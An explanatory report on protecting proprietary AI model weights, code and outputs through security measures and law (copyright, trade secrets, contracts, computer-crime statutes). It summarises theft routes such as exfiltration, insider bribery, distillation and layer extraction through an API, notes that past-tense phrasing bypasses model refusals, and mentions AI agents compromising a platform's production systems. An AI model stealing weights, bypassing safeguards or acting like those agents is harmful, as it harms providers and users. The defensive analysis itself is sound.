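# Physical and legal control over proprietary AI models: how providers prevent copying of code and weights

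## What can be copied, and the two ways to stop it

A proprietary AI model is one whose developer sells access to it without handing over the model itself. Customers of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google type a question into a chat window, or have their own software send it through an application programming interface (API), and the company's computers send back an answer. The files that produce the answer stay on those computers. They are very expensive to make but very easy to copy, and it is unclear how far the courts would help a company whose files got out. The companies therefore rely mostly on making copying difficult, with isolated networks, encryption, guarded buildings and an interface that returns only answers.

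### The parts of a model

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, describe them as arrays of numbers, often billions, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training starts from random values and adjusts them to improve the model's predictions. The result is an ordinary file. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has about 405 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up roughly 810 gigabytes, small enough for a portable hard drive.

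Weights do nothing without inference code, the software that carries out the model's calculations. Henderson and Lemley think that anyone who has the weights can usually rewrite this code without much trouble, though very small differences sometimes stop a model from working properly. The weights are therefore more useful to a thief than the inference code, which has nothing to run without them.

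*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, singles out the weights because they are the product of every expensive input: computing, data and improvements in method. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Those prices are out of date, but weights are worth stealing because training costs so much more than running the model, and a thief pays only to run it. The thief also needs the architecture, the plan of how the model's layers fit together, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

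Training code is the software that produces the weights. It prepares the data, runs the training and adjusts the result afterwards. Someone who copies it learns the company's methods but still has to find the data and pay for the chips. Product code is the software around the finished model, such as the chat application, the coding assistant and the connections to other tools. A copier can attach it to another model and offer a similar product. A rival can often achieve the same result lawfully. *Developing and protecting AI systems*, from the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, explains that a competitor who watches how a program behaves may write new code that does the same thing, generally without infringing copyright.

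Know-how is harder to locate. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines it as the techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems, and finds it scattered across code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads. Some of the most valuable ideas are very small. Experts at the study's workshop pointed out that an idea like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Yet such ideas save a great deal of hardware. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing that a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

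Stolen weights give a thief one model that is ready to run, while stolen know-how, such as a training method, improves every model the thief builds later. But the thief can use the method only with enough chips, data and engineers. A thief who lacks these might still sell it to someone better equipped.

The last things that can be copied are the model's outputs, the answers the company sells to its customers. One answer reveals little about the model, but a few hundred thousand are useful for training another model.

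Companies differ in which parts of a model they keep secret. The provider of a closed model keeps its weights secret, so others can only query it. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, though its developer may still keep the training data and training code secret.

### Three routes to a copy

Someone can copy a model without its owner's permission by taking its files, rebuilding it from leaked code or know-how, or using its outputs to imitate it. These methods differ most in how much work remains after the person obtains the material.

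| Route | What leaves the company | What the copier must still supply | What the copier ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the files | The weights | Chips to run the model, and inference code | The same model |
| Rebuilding | Code, documents, or what an employee remembers | Data, engineers and the chips for a full training run | A comparable model, and the means to build its successors |
| Imitation | Answers that the service sends out anyway | A model to start from, and a smaller training run | A model with some of the same abilities |

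Stealing the files gives the most complete copy, but it is also the theft defenders have the best chance of stopping, because a leading model's weights run to terabytes and a transfer that large is easier to notice or block. Information about architecture and methods is far smaller, and RAND notes that an engineer can carry it out in memory. Many more people also need to know it.

Imitating a model is called distillation, and it doesn't require a break-in. Researchers at Stanford did it cheaply in 2023 by sending many prompts to OpenAI's system and training Meta's first Llama model on the replies. The resulting model, Alpaca, gave answers similar to ChatGPT's despite being much smaller, as Henderson and Lemley recount. No cap on outgoing data would have stopped this, because the replies were meant to be sent out.

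### Before the copy and after it

Physical control is any arrangement that makes copying hard in practice, including locks, walls, encryption, isolated networks and access only through an interface. Legal control is a right that a court or a prosecutor can enforce against someone who copies or uses the model without permission. Physical control works against everyone before a copy exists, while legal control works afterwards against people the company can identify and reach.

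A strict limit on how fast data can leave the room where the weights are stored slows a dishonest employee, a criminal gang and a foreign intelligence service in the same way, though perhaps not enough to stop them. The company does not need to know which of them it is dealing with. A lawsuit, by contrast, requires a named defendant in a country whose courts will act. Contract terms cover even fewer people. Henderson and Lemley point out that a provider's terms of use bind only the people who deal with the provider, so if a customer posts a model's answers online and a competitor trains on them, the competitor has not agreed to those terms.

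Legal control can also prevent copying, because the prospect of prison or a ruinous lawsuit deters some people, especially employees, whose names and addresses the company already has. Legal control depends partly on physical control, too. Information generally counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that leaves its weights unprotected may lose its legal claim if they are copied. And companies often enforce their contracts by physical means. When OpenAI found that a developer had used its model to build an imitation of a US presidential candidate, in breach of its usage policies, it closed the developer's account. This required no court order, and it worked because the model was still on OpenAI's machines.

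The company loses this option once the weights are on someone else's machines. A copy of a weight file is identical to the original and runs without any contact with the company that made it, so the company has no way to cut off access. The company still has its own file, so it may not notice the theft for some time. Whoever has the copy can make more, and can also train away the model's refusals of harmful requests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight AI, likewise notes that developers cannot recall models they have published on purpose.

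In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to people who applied for access. On 3 March, about a week after applications opened, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central host to shut down. Meta sent takedown notices to sites carrying the model but gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices.

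### Who keeps the returns

Copying can reduce what economists call appropriability, the degree to which an innovator can keep the returns from an invention. The standard treatment is Teece's *Profiting From Technological Innovation* (1986), which examines why inventors so often lose out to followers. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the article, opens with the British firm EMI, which brought the CAT scanner to the US market in 1973. EMI had lost its lead within six years and left the business by the eighth, while latecomers continued to make money from scanners.

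One of the two main parts of Teece's explanation is the appropriability regime, which covers how easy the technology is to copy by its nature and how well the law protects it. The regime is tight for the formula of Coca-Cola syrup and loose for the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best plan under constraints. Written knowledge leaks more easily than tacit knowledge, which people can pass on only by showing others how to do the work. Secrecy helps only if a firm can release its product to the public and still hide how it works.

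A closed model meets that last condition unusually well. Teece's closest parallel is probably the petrochemical industry, where licensees of a process depended on its owner for the catalyst. They could not learn how to make the catalyst by analysing it, and the owner could cut off the supply if they broke the contract. An AI company that sells answers through an API has similar control over its customers.

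The other part is complementary assets, the things besides the invention that a firm needs to make money from it, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service. Where copying is easy, the profit tends to go to whoever controls these assets.

In *Old Moats for New Models*, a 2024 chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj apply the scheme to generative AI. They give patents little weight, partly because Google's researchers published the broad design of the transformer in 2017 and partly because the field moves faster than patent offices. They consider secrecy more effective, because companies can withhold weights and details of their training data, and much of the skill in training a model can't be learned from textbooks. They conclude that the leaders have a fairly tight regime for now, but they don't expect it to last, because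 engineers take their skills with them when they change jobs.

The chapter treats the Llama leak as a natural experiment. Within a month of it, outsiders had produced a string of improved versions, and by the end of 2023 start-ups and academic groups had based 30% of their new language models on Llama or its direct descendants. Yet customers kept flocking to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The chapter attributes this to six complementary assets that these firms held and no leak could transfer: computing infrastructure, the capacity to serve a model to millions of users, safety and governance procedures, influence over benchmarks, non-public training data, and the feedback that comes from having many users. Its central claim is that control of these assets will durably keep rivals out, while formal rights and secrecy will not, and that newcomers will end up building applications on a few large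 firms' models. In its view, the main hope for a more open market is a "rogue" giant such as Meta that gives its models away for its own reasons.

The Llama leak is a weak experiment because OpenAI's and Google's customers were not paying for Llama. It doesn't show what would happen to a company whose best current model leaked.

Later evidence supports the first half of the claim. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Much of that catching up is independent work without copying, but either way secrecy has not given the leaders a long head start. Later evidence supports the second half less well. Z.ai, the developer of the open-weight model GLM-5.3, is competing in foundation models, the layer from which, according to the chapter, large incumbents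 would shut newcomers out. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, another open model, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion. But Anthropic earned that revenue with rivals only months behind, which suggests that something other than secrecy kept its customers.

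Providers also guard weights to prevent misuse, which the NBER argument about profit doesn't cover. A group that wants a model for breaking into computer systems needs the weights and enough chips to run them, but not a sales force or user feedback. Even a short lead for closed models has some value against such a group, because defenders can use the time to repair their software. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put that lead in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026.

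A company protecting a model can work in a rough order. It starts with the law, because physical measures have to cover what the law does not. It then chooses which attackers to keep out, since stopping amateurs costs far less than stopping a state. After that, it can isolate the weights and limit what leaves the network, protect the weights while chips are using them, restrict what employees and contractors can take away, and serve customers without giving them the model. Some of these measures may fail, so the company also needs a plan for responding to a leak and people who test its defences by attacking them.

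## Working out which legal rights cover weights, code and outputs

A company deciding how much physical protection to buy needs to know what legal remedies it would have if that protection failed. No single right covers a whole model, and the weights, code and outputs fall under different rules that bind different people. Copyright, patents and the EU's database right can be enforced against anyone who copies or uses the protected thing, including strangers, while a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Trade secret law also reaches strangers, but only if they got the secret improperly, or knew or should have known that someone else had.

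Henderson and Lemley's article gives the fullest sceptical account of these rights under US law. They argue that a company with no copyright in its weights or outputs has little to license, because a licence is permission to do something the owner could otherwise forbid. The company can try to get the same control by contract, but federal copyright law may override a contract that amounts to a private copyright, and a contract that survives still doesn't bind third parties. Their claim about copyright holds up well, but the one about contracts is more open to dispute.

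### Copyright in the weights

US copyright covers original works of authorship in a fixed form, such as a book, a photograph or a computer program. Two of its limits make it harder to claim copyright in weights. The author must be human, and the Copyright Act excludes any procedure, process, system or method of operation, whatever form it takes.

In March 2023, the US Copyright Office said that human authorship depends on whether a person had creative control over the work and actually formed its expressive elements. It compared typing a prompt into an image generator to instructing a commissioned artist, where the customer says what to depict and the artist decides how. Henderson and Lemley think training a model is much the same. Engineers choose the data and the method, and an algorithm then sets billions of weights. The engineers can push a model towards a political viewpoint by training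 it on texts that express that viewpoint, but they don't choose the value of any particular weight. Newer techniques let them edit some specific behaviours directly, though these techniques affect only a small part of what a model does.

Weights also look like the functional matter that the statute excludes, since they are in effect the procedure by which a computer turns an input into an output. One objection is that someone who steals a weight file copies every number in it. US courts have treated verbatim copying of object code, the ones and zeros of a finished program, as infringement since at least *Apple v. Franklin* in 1983, even though hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of source code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote an original from which the weights derive.

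A better reply is based on the human choices in training, and it has a precedent in photography. In *Reconciling Copyright Originality for Photography and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law firm Covington recounts a nineteenth-century case in which defendants told the US Supreme Court that photographs were "merely mechanical". The Court took the argument seriously but found for the photographer, Napoleon Sarony, who had posed Oscar Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies and arranged the light. An AI developer could argue that its staff made similar choices when they selected the data, designed the architecture and wrote examples of good answers, and that the machine only carried out their plan. The developer would have a stronger claim than someone who types a one-line prompt.

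But Sarony's choices were visible in the photograph, whereas a developer's choices can't be seen in a weight file and show up only in how the model behaves. That behaviour is functional, and copyright excludes functional matter, so a developer who proves authorship may still lose.

Recent rulings have not settled whether copyright covers weights. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC held that a human must be the author of a work in the first instance, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. A refusal to hear a case decides nothing about its merits, so the law firm Knobbe Martens goes too far in its commentary, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, when it treats the refusal as in effect applying the rule nationwide. Another firm, Morgan Lewis, notes in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) that the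 Court can still take up human authorship in a later case. The ruling is also of little help with weights because, as Knobbe Martens points out, Thaler named his machine as the author and waived the argument that he was the author himself, whereas a developer would name its engineers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (August 2026) agrees that weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright but finds no settled precedent.

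Developers could also argue that the weights are a compilation. US copyright protects a creative selection or arrangement of material, but the Supreme Court held in *Feist* (1991) that an ordinary telephone directory is not creative enough, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that scraping everything available on the internet is creative enough either. A developer could instead write some texts, train the model until it memorised them, and argue that the weights contain copies of its works. Henderson and Lemley think no AI company would risk making this argument, because authors and publishers are suing these companies on the theory that models contain copies of their books and articles.

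That theory is unresolved too. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) finds that the Copyright Act doesn't settle whether weights count as a copy of the training works, and European courts disagree. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that a Munich court held OpenAI responsible for reproducing song lyrics, while the UK High Court refused to treat Stability AI's image model as an infringing copy of Getty Images' pictures. A company defending itself in such cases wants the court to find that its weights contain no copies, so it would find it hard to argue the opposite when someone steals them.

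The most direct ruling on copied weights comes from China. The National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) describes an appeal decided on 31 March 2025. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, had trained a model on artists' drawings and matching real-life data to turn users' photos and videos into animated characters. Yiruike then launched a similar effect in its B612 app. The court found the two models' architecture and layer data nearly identical, and noted that Yiruike had produced no evidence of substantial differences. It upheld the judgment for Douyin under a general clause of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, reasoning that Douyin had invested heavily and gained a competitive advantage, which Yiruike had taken without permission. But it did not accept that copyright covered the model.

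A US developer could not count on the same result. Federal copyright law displaces most state unfair-competition claims based on copying, and Henderson and Lemley note that courts in generative AI cases have rejected some of these claims for this reason. The Beijing case also depended on comparing the two models' parameters, and a developer who suspects theft usually has no access to its rival's weights before it sues.

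### Copyright in code and outputs

Code is the easiest asset to protect by copyright, because programmers write it. Anyone who copies a company's training code or product code without permission probably infringes, even if they never dealt with the company. Copyright covers the text of the code but not the methods, so a rival who reads a leaked file and writes a new program using the same idea may be safe from a copyright claim, though not from a trade secret claim.

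Copyright in inference code gives a company little control over stolen weights, because a thief can run them with other software. Even if the company designed its weights to work only with its own code, others could reverse-engineer the interface between the two, and the Supreme Court's decision in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) suggests that this would be fair use.

The human-authorship rule may also reduce copyright protection for code. The Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose and disclaim the AI-generated parts of a work. In Henderson and Lemley's example, a journalist can claim the article as a whole and the passages they wrote, but not the passages a machine wrote. By the same reasoning, a company whose models write much of its software may hold copyright in less of that software than it assumes.

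A model's answers have the least protection. The provider didn't write them, and the Copyright Office thinks the user who typed the prompt usually didn't either. The Office registered the arrangement of a graphic novel illustrated with AI-generated images but refused to register the individual images. Any protected human expression in an answer probably comes from the prompt, which belongs to the user. OpenAI's terms also assign its interest in the output, "if any", to the user, and Anthropic's do the same for users who comply with its terms. A rival who copies answers in bulk therefore doesn't infringe the provider's copyright.

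### The EU database right

The EU has another right that might cover weights. Directive 96/9 lets the maker of a database stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it. The right lasts 15 years and doesn't require creativity. *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, an article on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog, argues that a weight file could qualify.

A database in this sense is a collection of independent items, arranged systematically or methodically, that people can access individually. The EU's Court of Justice held in *OPAP* that the items must be separable without losing their value. This requirement is hard for weights to meet, because a single weight means nothing outside its file. The article relies on a later case, *Verlag Esterbauer*, in which the court accepted that a topographical map could be a database and judged an extracted item by its value to any third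 party interested in it. That broadens the test, but probably no third party would be interested in a single weight.

The other requirement is a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. In *BHB v William Hill*, a dispute over horse-racing data, the court counted money spent on finding and collecting existing material but not money spent on creating new material. Training a model costs a great deal, but most of that money goes into creating the weights.

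A piece published by Wolters Kluwer offers two ways around this. The first is that the weights are only numbers, which already existed, and that training finds and arranges them. But every list consists of numbers or words that already existed, so on this argument the court's distinction would exclude nothing. The second is that training structures a mass of raw data, which might count as investment in presentation. This is more plausible, because training does condense the data, but the resulting file doesn't present the data in a form anybody could consult.

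If a court accepted the argument, the right would bind even people who had no contract with the developer. It would also cover modified versions of the weights that still contained a substantial part of the original, and a major retraining might start a new 15-year term. But only makers based in the EU can hold the right, so the leading American developers could not use it, and US law has no equivalent.

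### Patents

A patent gives its owner a monopoly over a new and non-obvious invention, usually for 20 years. Unlike copyright and trade secret law, it applies even to people who arrive at the same invention independently. A new training method or a faster way of running a model might qualify, but a particular set of weights or a model's output probably would not, because it is data.

Patents are poorly suited to protecting a closed model. The applicant has to publish a description good enough for other specialists to follow, which discloses what the company is trying to keep secret. A patent on a training method is also difficult to enforce, because a rival uses the method inside its own data centre, where the patent owner can't see it. US courts refuse patents on abstract ideas, and European patent law excludes mathematical methods and computer programs as such, so the applicant has to tie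 the method to some technical result. Patents are better suited to methods that rivals would soon discover anyway, or that customers could discover by taking a product apart.

### What contracts can add

Without copyright, a provider has to rely on contractual promises. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all forbid customers to use their services to build competing AI. To enforce such a term, the provider must show that the customer agreed to it.

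US courts usually enforce online terms if the user had reasonable notice of them. Henderson and Lemley describe how, in 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, classified the common ways of presenting terms. Users are bound when they click to agree, but generally not when the terms are merely posted somewhere on the site. A sign-in page that mentions the terms beside the button falls between the two. ChatGPT had a page of that kind, while Anthropic required people to accept its terms before opening an account. Providers can easily meet these standards, but only if they control who has access. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a court held that Meta's terms did not cover a company that had scraped public pages without logging in.

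The harder issue is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contract law is state law, and section 301 of the Copyright Act overrides state-law rights equivalent to copyright. To decide whether a contract claim is equivalent, most courts ask whether it requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from a claim about copying.

*ML Genius v. Google* (2022) shows how a provider could lose a suit over its terms of service. Genius ran a website where fans transcribed song lyrics. It accused Google of taking the transcriptions and showing them in search results, which reduced traffic to its site. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of service. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected the claim because it sought to control copying, which copyright law governs. Henderson and Lemley think an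 AI company is in almost exactly this position when it tries to stop a rival from training on its outputs. The lack of copyright in the outputs doesn't help the company, because Congress left some material free for everyone to use, and a contract restricting its use would defeat that purpose.

A California judge, William Alsup, reached a similar result by different reasoning in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). X had sued a company that scraped and sold public posts, which belonged to X's users. The judge held that enforcing X's terms would obstruct federal copyright policy by giving X a private copyright system, removing the defence of fair use, and restricting material that the law leaves free to use. Henderson and Lemley think a ban on training rival models has all these faults. AI companies that tried to enforce such a ban would also look inconsistent in court, since they defend their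 own scraping as fair use.

Other courts do enforce such contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold a database of telephone listings under terms that banned commercial use, and a buyer resold the data. The Seventh Circuit enforced the terms, reasoning that a contract binds only those who agree to it and so isn't equivalent to copyright. The facts resemble distillation too, because the listings had little or no copyright protection and the buyer accepted standard terms and then competed with the seller. A 2017 survey by the legal scholar Guy Rub counted five federal appeals courts that took the same view, including the Ninth Circuit, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Henderson and Lemley now consider the Ninth Circuit's position doubtful. Courts also disagree about contracts that prohibit reverse engineering, and the Federal Circuit enforced one in *Bowers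 v. Baystate* (2003).

A provider could also turn part of the sceptics' argument against them. Section 301 displaces state-law claims only over the kinds of material that copyright deals with. If weights are a machine-made, functional object, a court might decide that they fall outside that field and that federal law therefore does not displace claims over them. The Eleventh Circuit reasoned this way about ideas in *Dunlap v. G&L Holding* (2004). Henderson and Lemley call the decision an outlier and point out that preemption covers facts in a literary work, even though facts have no human author either. But they acknowledge that no court had squarely decided the matter for machine-written works. Their answer is convincing for outputs such as essays, which are the kind of thing copyright covers, whoever or whatever wrote them, but less convincing for weights, which are a file of numbers.

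Preemption also depends on the type of contract. Judge Alsup distinguished X's mass-market terms from a deal that two sophisticated parties negotiate at arm's length. A signed agreement with a cloud host or a large customer is therefore more likely to survive preemption than terms accepted on a sign-up page, particularly if it includes a promise to pay. Terms against harmful uses, such as impersonating real people, are also more likely to survive than terms against competition, because they serve a purpose other than controlling copies. A ban on competition faces other legal obstacles even if it is not preempted. California voids most non-compete agreements, and antitrust courts are more suspicious of a company that makes access conditional on a promise not to compete than of one that simply refuses access.

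A provider's contract terms don't bind people who never agreed to them. A customer who runs queries for someone else may not breach the terms either, since providers generally let customers share their outputs. If a customer does breach them, the provider has to calculate its loss from the copying of text that it says it doesn't own.

Perhaps for these reasons, no model developer had sued for damages or an injunction under its terms of use when Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025. They suggest that the companies also fear the precedent a win would set. Many websites now ban AI training in their own terms, and a ruling that made such terms enforceable would hurt the companies that scrape those sites.

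European law gives providers more freedom to restrict use by contract. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice held that the Database Directive doesn't stop the owner of an unprotected database from restricting its use by contract. These restrictions are still subject to national contract law and competition law, and, as with American contracts, they don't bind third parties.

### Laws against breaking in

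Two US statutes deal with getting past a barrier. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law, forbids anyone to circumvent a technical measure, such as encryption or a password, that controls access to a copyrighted work, or to make tools for doing so.

The ban on circumvention depends on copyright, so a thief who decrypts a stolen weight file may not violate it if the weights aren't copyrighted. The provider would then have to argue that the encryption also protected something that is, such as code stored in the same package. EU law has a similar ban with a similar weakness.

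The measure must also be a real barrier. Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* reports that a New York judge ruled in December 2025 that ignoring robots.txt, the file listing which pages of a website automated visitors should leave alone, is not circumvention. But in a 2026 case about YouTube, Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports, a California judge found that video makers had plausibly alleged that TikTok's owner got around at least some of the site's technical protections to collect training material. The plaintiffs in both cases were protecting articles or videos by human authors, whereas an AI provider suing over its weights would have no such works to protect.

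A model's trained refusals probably don't count as an access control. Researchers have bypassed them with methods as simple as putting a question in the past tense. Henderson and Lemley report that in 2024 the Copyright Office took the position that neither bypassing a model's guardrails nor removing them by further training violates section 1201.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking. It applies to people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have, whether or not what they find is under copyright. It plainly covers an outsider who breaks into a company's network and copies the weights.

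Until 2021, many courts also applied the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to people who had permission to use a system but broke the owner's rules. The Supreme Court ended this in *Van Buren v. United States*, which held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a system that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. A customer who pays for an API and trains a rival model on the answers therefore doesn't violate the Act merely by breaching the terms. A banned customer who gets around the login system has a weaker defence. Some legal scholars argue that tricking a model into answering a forbidden question could count as unauthorised access, but Henderson and Lemley find it a stretch to call this hacking.

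After *Van Buren*, if every engineer's account can open the folder that holds the weights, an engineer who copies them for a competitor may not have exceeded authorised access under the Act, though trade secret law still applies. If the company has closed that folder to most accounts, an engineer who gets in anyway has probably committed a federal crime. Similarly, a 2013 EU directive requires member states to make unauthorised access a crime where the intruder overcomes a security measure.

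### Trade secrets depend on keeping the secret

Trade secret law fits weights best, because it doesn't require an author, creativity or publication. Under the federal test, as Tishler (2026) explains in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, the information must have economic value because others don't generally know it and can't readily find it out, and the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. In her view, the weights of leading models and the methods behind them meet this test comfortably. Unpublished code meets it too. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that companies are turning to these suits because, according to lawyers, other protection for AI technology is thin.

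If a company keeps its weights on a shared drive, lets contractors download them and keeps no record of the downloads, a defendant can argue that the company never treated the file as secret. A court that agrees will find no trade secret, however valuable the file. The company can counter that argument with access lists, encryption, confidentiality agreements and logs, and the logs also help to prove who took the file. The protections that count as reasonable change with the technology. After AI agents compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, Nealon's *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue* advised companies updating their trade secret protection to examine what their own agents can access.

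The legal standard is much lower than the security standard. A court asks whether the company's measures were reasonable, and a company could meet that test and still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service beyond the reach of any court. A company with weights worth stealing will therefore want to do far more than the legal test requires.

Trade secret law also lets competitors use information, such as a training method, that they discover through their own experiments or learn by taking apart a product they bought. Henderson and Lemley explain that this freedom is part of the reason state trade secret law can coexist with federal patent and copyright law. If states could forbid reverse engineering, they would in effect be giving inventors a patent without an examination or an expiry date.

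The owner therefore has to prove that the defendant acquired or used the secret wrongfully, which is hard when a rival holds the evidence. In June 2026 a California federal judge dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI and did not allow xAI to amend its complaint again. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that the judge did so because xAI had failed for a second time to allege plausibly that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees, and showing that staff had moved to a competitor was not enough.

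Weights can also permanently stop being a secret if a thief posts them online and they spread widely, whereas any copyright in them would survive publication. The thief remains liable, but the owner may have no claim against people who later download the file without reason to suspect theft. Federal law covers anyone who "knew or had reason to know" of the wrongdoing, and Tishler finds it unclear how that applies to a start-up that builds on a public model and only later learns where the model came from.

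The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 uses much the same definition, including the requirement of reasonable steps, and also treats independent discovery as lawful. It allows people to study and test a product they have lawfully obtained unless they are under a valid legal duty not to, so contracts can restrict this somewhat more than they can in the US.

### Why imitation is a hard case

Distillation through a public interface uses only answers the provider meant to send out. As of May 2026, Tishler knew of no published decision on whether such distillation violates trade secret law.

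An imitator who buys access to a model and studies its behavior to build a competitor sees this as ordinary reverse engineering. The provider, however, regards everything the model learned during an expensive training run as a secret. It chose to sell answers and keep the model, so someone who uses the answers to reconstruct the model's abilities is taking what the provider held back. The imitator has usually also agreed not to do this.

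The closest precedent Tishler cites for distillation is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). Compulife ran a public website that gave life-insurance quotes, and the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million of them in four days. Each quote was public, but the Eleventh Circuit held that taking so many might still be improper, because no human visitor could have done it. The court compared the bot's collection to photographing a secret from the air when the owner has hidden it only from people on the ground. Tishler thinks a court could easily apply the same reasoning to distillation.

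The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the quotes came out of Compulife's database, so anyone who collected enough of them had a copy of part of it, whereas distillation produces a different set of weights that behaves similarly. Second, the website was built for people, not bots, while an API is built for software to send queries in bulk. A provider that charges by volume can't easily treat high volume as a sign of theft.

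Deception is a better basis for a claim, because US trade secret law counts misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A court could rule against the use of false identities without deciding whether an honest customer may reverse engineer the model. Without deception, the provider has to argue that its terms of use made otherwise lawful reverse engineering improper, and Henderson and Lemley expect that argument to face the same preemption problem as a contract claim.

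Some attacks extract part of the model itself. Researchers have recovered the exact values of certain layers of a closed model through its interface. The provider has a stronger trade secret claim over these values than over any collection of the model's answers. But the person who extracted them also has a better defence, because working out a product's hidden parts by testing it is the classic form of reverse engineering.

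Even under a favourable rule, the provider would struggle to prove distillation. Tishler imagines a defendant who admits to collecting the answers but says it used them only to check its own model's work. Checking and distilling both involve large numbers of structured queries, so the provider's records would look much the same either way. The provider would therefore need evidence from inside the defendant's training system.

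Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes an October proposal in Congress for federal guidance on countering distillation attacks. The guidance would help companies detect and block imitators, but it would not by itself give those companies a right to sue.

The table gives the likely position for each asset.

| Asset | Right | Likely strength in the US | Likely strength in the EU | Who can be sued |
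|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copyright | Weak | Weak | Anyone who copies them |
| Weights | Database right | Does not exist | Doubtful, and only for makers based in the EU | Anyone who extracts or reuses a substantial part |
| Weights | Trade secret | Strong while they stay secret | Strong while they stay secret | The thief, and anyone who knew or should have known of the theft |
| Weights | Ban on circumvention | Weak without a copyrighted work behind the barrier | Weak for a similar reason | Anyone who breaks the protection |
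| Code | Copyright | Strong for what humans wrote | Strong for what humans wrote | Anyone who copies it |
| Code and training methods | Trade secret | Strong, but not against independent discovery | Strong, but not against independent discovery | The thief, and anyone who knew or should have known of the theft |
| Training methods | Patent | Possible, at the price of publication | Possible but narrower, at the same price | Anyone who uses the method |
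| Outputs | Copyright | Very weak for the provider | Very weak for the provider | In practice, nobody |
| Outputs | Contract | Uncertain, and different from one federal circuit to another | Better, subject to national law | Customers who agreed to the terms |
| Outputs used for imitation | Trade secret | Unsettled, stronger where there is deception | Unsettled | The imitator, and perhaps those who knowingly use the result |
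| Anything on the company's computers | Computer-crime law | Strong against break-ins, weak against misuse of permitted access | Strong against those who overcome a security measure | The intruder |

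## Deciding how strong the protection must be

Trade secret law requires only reasonable measures, so a company that wants stronger protection must decide which attackers it wants to stop and then determine what measures that would take. The usual scale for this decision comes from RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, which sorts attackers into five classes and describes a security level meant to stop each one.

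### How RAND built the scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six national security officials. The others were security specialists from industry, independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats. With their help, the researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. They included a method if they found evidence that someone had used it in a real attack. Without such evidence, they included it if several experts said that secret cases existed, or if most of those who commented thought the method was new but likely.

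The 38 methods fall into nine categories, four of which cover ordinary hacking. An attacker can run unauthorised code on the company's machines, steal or guess passwords, break the access control system, or bypass it, perhaps by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. A fifth category covers attacks specific to AI, including distillation. The other four are eavesdropping on cables or on the signals that equipment gives off, entering the building, tampering with a supplier's products, and bribing, blackmailing or planting an employee. Some of these methods are cheap; for example, a USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs $180.

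The experts scored how feasible each attack method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic security. RAND then placed each defence in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it counters. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for the three weakest classes and higher for at least one of the two strongest, so a company that only wants to keep criminals out can skip the defences against those eight.

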